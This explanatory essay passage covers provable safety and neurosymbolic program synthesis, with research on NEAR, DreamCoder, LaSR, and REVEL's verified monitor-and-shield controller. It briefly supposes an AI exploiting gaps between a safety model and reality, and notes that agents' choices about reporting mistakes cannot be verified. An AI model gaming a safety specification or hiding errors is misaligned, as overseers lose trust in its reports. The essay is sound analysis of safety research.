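The main objection is that nobody can write a formal definition of harm that works in the open world. Whether medical advice is harmful depends on the patient's body, what the patient does next, and facts that nobody told the AI. The xv6 work strengthens this objection, because two experts got details of computer hardware wrong even though people had designed and documented that hardware and the experts could easily test it. Human bodies and societies are much harder to model. A capable AI might also find actions that are safe in the model but harmful in reality, especially if its developers trained it to score well in that model.

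One reply is to prove narrower properties. Engineers do not need a general definition of harm to require that an AI controlling an infusion pump never exceed a maximum dose. They can also allow for uncertainty by proving that the risk stays below some limit across a whole range of possible models. This helps if one of those models is accurate, but the proof cannot show that one is.

Another reply is to use the AI only to produce things that people can check, such as a compiler with a proof that it meets their specification. As with xv6, the AI itself would then not need to be reliable.

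These replies make a good case for requiring proofs when an AI has a narrow job and engineers can state the dangers in advance. They are much less convincing for a general-purpose assistant, because most of the harm it could do depends on how people respond to what it tells them. Developers can realistically prove limits on which files, devices and networks such an assistant can use, but they have no comparable way to prove that its advice is safe.

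## Understanding the World Through Code: learning models that can be read as programs

The researchers in Understanding the World Through Code wanted to help scientists turn measurements into theories, written as programs that people could read and test. They started with data, whereas DeepSpec's researchers started with specifications and proved that code met them. Armando Solar-Lezama of MIT led the five-year, $10 million Expedition, with partners at Penn, Caltech, Rice, UT Austin and Stanford.

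When NSF announced the award in March 2020, it said machine learning could already find interesting events in large datasets but was less suited to devising hypotheses or new experiments. The team chose four test areas: organic chemistry, RNA splicing (how cells cut and rejoin genetic messages), cognitive and behavioral science, and computer systems. Trust was a side issue, which NSF raised only at the end of the award abstract, adding that the techniques would suit any setting that needs more interpretable models "with strong requirements on their desired behavior."

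MIT's share of the award, about $2.2 million, was due to run until March 2025. No final report appears to be public, so the best evidence of the project's results is in research papers, though it is often unclear which ones the award funded. NSF's records do link the award to *Neurosymbolic Programming for Science* (2022), which discusses how scientists could use these methods and gives examples from animal behavior.

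NEAR and REVEL, two of the algorithms described below, are more loosely connected to the Expedition. Swarat Chaudhuri of UT Austin helped develop both. In *Swarat Chaudhuri’s Research Statement*, he writes that he is part of the Expedition and presents both algorithms as work in the field it funds. The two papers acknowledge NSF but don't name the Expedition. They also came out within six months of its start, so much of the work probably predates it.

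### Choosing a structure and its numbers

Researchers in the field call these models neurosymbolic programs. *Neurosymbolic Programming* (Chaudhuri, Ellis and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes symbolic components, which are code or at least have a partial specification, from neural components, which are trained networks that nobody specified in advance. For example, a network might locate two mice in a video, and a line of code might then check whether they are less than 4 centimeters apart. The field also includes methods that use neural networks to find programs with no neural components.

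To learn such a program from data, an algorithm has to choose its structure and its numbers together. "If the distance is less than *a*, the mice are sniffing" is a structure, and *a* = 4 is a number that completes it. The algorithm looks for the combination with the lowest total cost:

total cost = λ · s(α) + ζ(α, θ)

Here α is the structure and θ is the list of numbers. The complexity s(α) is the sum of a small penalty for each grammar rule used to build the program. The error ζ is the share of cases the program gets wrong, and λ sets how much weight complexity gets relative to accuracy.

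Finding good numbers for a fixed structure is fairly easy. If the language smooths out abrupt "if–then" choices, a small change in a number changes the result slightly, so the algorithm can keep adjusting the numbers in the direction that reduces the error. Finding a good structure is harder because structures do not change gradually, and the number of possible structures grows exponentially with program length, as it did for ExCAPE's solvers.

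Noisy data add a further difficulty. CEGIS can reject a program after one counterexample, but even the best model of mouse behavior will mislabel some clips, so a single mistake is not enough to reject a model. The algorithm has to fit each program structure's numerical parameters before it can evaluate the structure.

### A neural network in the gap

*Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics* (Shah, Zhan and colleagues, 2020) introduced NEAR, which reduces the number of program structures the algorithm has to try. NEAR builds programs from the top down, so most of the programs it considers are unfinished. It fills each gap in an unfinished program with a neural network and trains the result on the data. A flexible network can approximate almost any code that might go in the gap, so the trained program's error is roughly the lowest that any finished version could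 achieve.

Suppose biologists want to recognize sniffing from two measurements, the distance between two mice and their speed. With made-up numbers and λ set to 1, the search might begin with three unfinished programs:

| Unfinished program | Complexity so far | Error with a network in the gap | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses speed only | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Uses distance only | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
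| Uses both | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The search first completes the program with the lowest estimate. Suppose the best rule using both measurements is "sniffing if the distance is under 5 centimeters and the speed is under 10 centimeters per second." Its complexity is 0.08 and its error is 0.10, for a total of 0.18. The estimate for distance alone is 0.13, so a rule using only distance might have a lower total, and the search tries that next. It finds "sniffing if the distance is under 4 centimeters", with a complexity of 0.03, an error of 0.13 and a total of 0.16.

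Any program that used only speed would score at least 0.31, so the search can stop without writing one. If the biologists halved λ, the longer rule would have the lower score, 0.14 against 0.145.

The estimates are reliable only if the networks train well, because a badly trained network's error is too high and may lead the search to abandon a good branch. Shah and colleagues proved that if no estimate is too high by more than ε, the final program's cost is within ε of the best possible.

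### Programs for mice and flies

Shah and colleagues tested NEAR on recordings of pairs of mice that experts had labeled frame by frame. One of the resulting programs recognized sniffing with 87 percent accuracy, compared with 89 percent for a recurrent neural network, which is designed for sequences. The program contains only nine learned numbers. In the researchers' interpretation, it classifies the mice as sniffing if they are close together or, when they are not, if their accelerations are similar.

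Accuracy can be misleading here because a program that rarely reports an uncommon behavior will still be right most of the time. The researchers therefore chose programs by F1 score, which is high only if a program finds most of the real sniffs and reports few false ones. Over three trials, the better version of NEAR averaged an F1 score of 0.446, close to the neural network's 0.481. A simple search that tried programs in order of complexity had slightly higher accuracy than NEAR, but its F1 score was 0.221.

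Using readable programs reduced accuracy much more on a fruit fly dataset with seven kinds of action. NEAR's best programs were right 87.6 percent of the time and the neural network was right 96.3 percent of the time, so the programs made more than three times as many mistakes.

The researchers also varied λ for the mouse data. With a heavy penalty on complexity, NEAR produced a very short program with an F1 score of 0.22. It labeled the mice as sniffing if the intruder was near the right side of the cage and both mice were near the bottom. A biologist can immediately see that this rule relies on where sniffing happened to occur in these recordings and might fail in another cage. With a lighter penalty, the score rose to 0.46, but the program was longer and the researchers found it harder to interpret. It still used the mice's positions.

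### DreamCoder: learning the language as well

A user of NEAR has to supply the language, meaning the basic operations from which it builds programs. DreamCoder, a system by Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, adds to its own language as it solves problems. It repeats three steps:

- Solving: a neural network predicts which functions are likely to help with each task, and the system tries programs in order of likelihood.
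- Extracting: the system rewrites its solutions to reveal code they have in common, and adds that code to its library as a new function. Programs that double every number in a list and subtract one from every number both contain "do this to every item."
- Training: the network practices on tasks the system has solved and on random problems made from the library. The researchers call this step dreaming.

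New functions make programs shorter, which can greatly reduce the number of candidates. That number is roughly the number of options at each step raised to the power of the program's length. With ten options, there are 10^32 programs of 32 steps. If a larger library offers 30 options but the program needs only five steps, there are about 24 million. Training the network reduces the number of options worth trying.

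DreamCoder's sorting program takes five function calls with the learned library and 32 with only the original operations. The system found the short version in under ten minutes. The researchers estimated that a brute-force search for the long version would take more than 10^72 years.

On 108 text-editing problems from the 2017 SyGuS competition, DreamCoder solved 3.7 percent before learning and 79.6 percent afterward, with ten minutes for each problem. With the competition's higher computing limits, it solved 84.3 percent, compared with 82.4 percent for that year's best solver. DreamCoder used one learned library for every problem, whereas the competition supplied a separate hand-made set of operations for each.

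The result closest to the Expedition's aim was in physics. The researchers gave DreamCoder numerical examples of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, along with arithmetic and some basic list operations. After eight cycles it had learned 93 percent of them. It first built vector algebra, then a general inverse-square formula that it used for both gravity and electric force. DreamCoder rediscovered these laws under easy conditions, since the researchers had generated the data from known equations. They acknowledged that much real-world data is far messier.

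DreamCoder seems to have influenced the Expedition more than it resulted from it. Solar-Lezama was one of its developers, but the paper appeared only two months after the award began, and its acknowledgments list other funders. But NSF's repository of research papers includes the 2021 conference version of *DreamCoder*, so the Expedition may have supported later work on it.

### Language models propose the programs

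Researchers now often use a large language model to guide the search instead of a small network trained for one kind of problem. Chaudhuri's 2025 survey, *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, gives the example of LaSR, which looks for equations that fit data. LaSR uses an evolutionary search, which repeatedly modifies the better candidates. A language model steers this search and draws out general concepts to guide later attempts. Researchers used LaSR to discover a new scaling law for language models, a formula for how their performance changes as developers scale them up.

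*Chemical classification program synthesis using generative artificial intelligence* applies a similar loop to chemistry. A language model writes a program that decides whether a molecule belongs to a chemical class, then revises it over several rounds. For one class of molecules, the first program scored 0.89 and later versions gradually improved, with one setback. The researchers published every version, so a chemist can follow each change and the reason for it.

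They also found that more powerful language models typically wrote longer and more complex programs. NEAR applies a penalty for every rule, so its programs stay short unless extra length improves accuracy enough to outweigh the penalty. A language model has no such penalty unless its users add one, so a better model may produce programs that people find harder to read.

### A controller with a verified fallback

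The case for readable models is stronger when a program controls a machine. An engineer can read a short controller, and a verifier can often check it for every possible input. A large neural network is much harder to verify because it has no separate parts with their own specifications. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that checking even simple properties of deep networks is NP-hard.

*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) presents REVEL, a reinforcement learning system that combines a neural controller with a short verified one. In reinforcement learning, a controller improves by trial and error, so an ordinary learner might crash a robot many times before it learns to avoid obstacles. REVEL must never enter an unsafe state, even during training.

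In REVEL, the neural network proposes each action, and a monitor computes the worst state that could follow. If that state is in a set the verifier has proved safe, the action goes ahead. Otherwise a simple program, called a shield, takes over. The safe set must include every starting state and no unsafe ones, and the shield must keep the system inside it, even in the worst case.

For example, a car approaching a wall at 20 meters per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 meters per second each second, needs 40 meters to stop. At 65 meters from the wall, the network proposes holding its speed for one second. The monitor allows this because the car would still have enough room to stop, at 45 meters away. A second later the network proposes the same thing, but that would leave the car only 25 meters away. The shield brakes instead, and the car stops 5 meters from the wall. The proof covers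 only the braking rule and the monitor, so the car won't crash whatever the network proposes.

Earlier researchers, including André Platzer, who had worked on the CMACS cruise-control proof, had used fixed shields. A fixed shield can be too cautious and keep the network from learning better behavior, so REVEL updates its shield during training. After the network has improved, REVEL searches for a new shield that imitates the improved controller as closely as possible but is still simple enough to verify. It checks each candidate with abstract interpretation, one of the methods CMACS set out to extend.

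The team compared REVEL on ten control problems with a standard learning method that penalized unsafe actions and a method designed for safe learning. Each of these two methods broke the safety rules on eight problems. In a cruise-control task, the standard method averaged four violations per training run, and the one designed for safety averaged 673. REVEL's proofs ruled out violations throughout training, and REVEL performed about as well as the standard method, or better, on seven problems. It also clearly outperformed a fixed shield on four.

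The proofs took a lot of computing time. On one driving task, REVEL took about 16 minutes to train the network and seven hours to update the shield. Verifying the networks directly would have been even less practical, because the best available tools could not verify any of them within half an hour.

REVEL's guarantee also depends on a worst-case model of each environment and a first safe shield, both of which the researchers supplied by hand. Anderson and colleagues warn that inexperienced users who get the model or the safety rule wrong could gain a false sense of security.

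### Readable programs against large networks

Readable models can be less accurate, as in the fruit fly results. REVEL avoids this loss, partly because its network still chooses most of the actions. Programs do best when a few measured quantities, such as distance and speed, contain most of the relevant information, and they are much less useful for open-ended language. Chaudhuri acknowledges that the approach is "applicable in principle but not yet in practice" to answering complex questions about general text and controlling robots in the real world.

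Another objection is that the neural parts are still opaque. REVEL avoids this problem by proving that the system is safe whatever the network does, but that works only when a simple program can take over and the monitor has accurate information. If a car's neural network fails to detect a wall, the car will crash even though the monitor calculates the stopping distance correctly. The proof also doesn't explain why the network chooses one safe action over another, which a scientist looking for a theory would want to know.

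General-purpose language models pose the most serious challenge, because they became good at programming, mathematics and many other tasks without a specially designed language or a search over program structures. In his 2025 survey, Chaudhuri argues that these models help with the field's two main problems. They can generate whole programs, which reduces the need for explicit search, and they may be able to translate informal requirements into formal specifications. He also argues that the field's search methods are still useful because programs unlike those in a model's training data remain hard to generate.

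The first part of this reply is convincing, and LaSR and the chemistry programs are good evidence for it. The claim about unfamiliar programs is less convincing now that general-purpose coding agents have written most of the new xv6 proof.

Chaudhuri also suggests that agents which write code, run it and learn from the results are neurosymbolic systems. By that definition, the approach is already a great success. Penn Engineering's *Neurosymbolic Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2025) makes a more cautious claim. One of the Expedition's partner universities published it seven months after the award was due to end, and it still says that success in the field "would" bring a breakthrough in trustworthy and interpretable AI.

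The broader definition does little to support the original safety argument. Engineers can verify a short controller that a coding agent writes. But the agent's own decisions, such as which files to change or whether to report a mistake, still come from a large neural network, and engineers have no short program to verify in its place.
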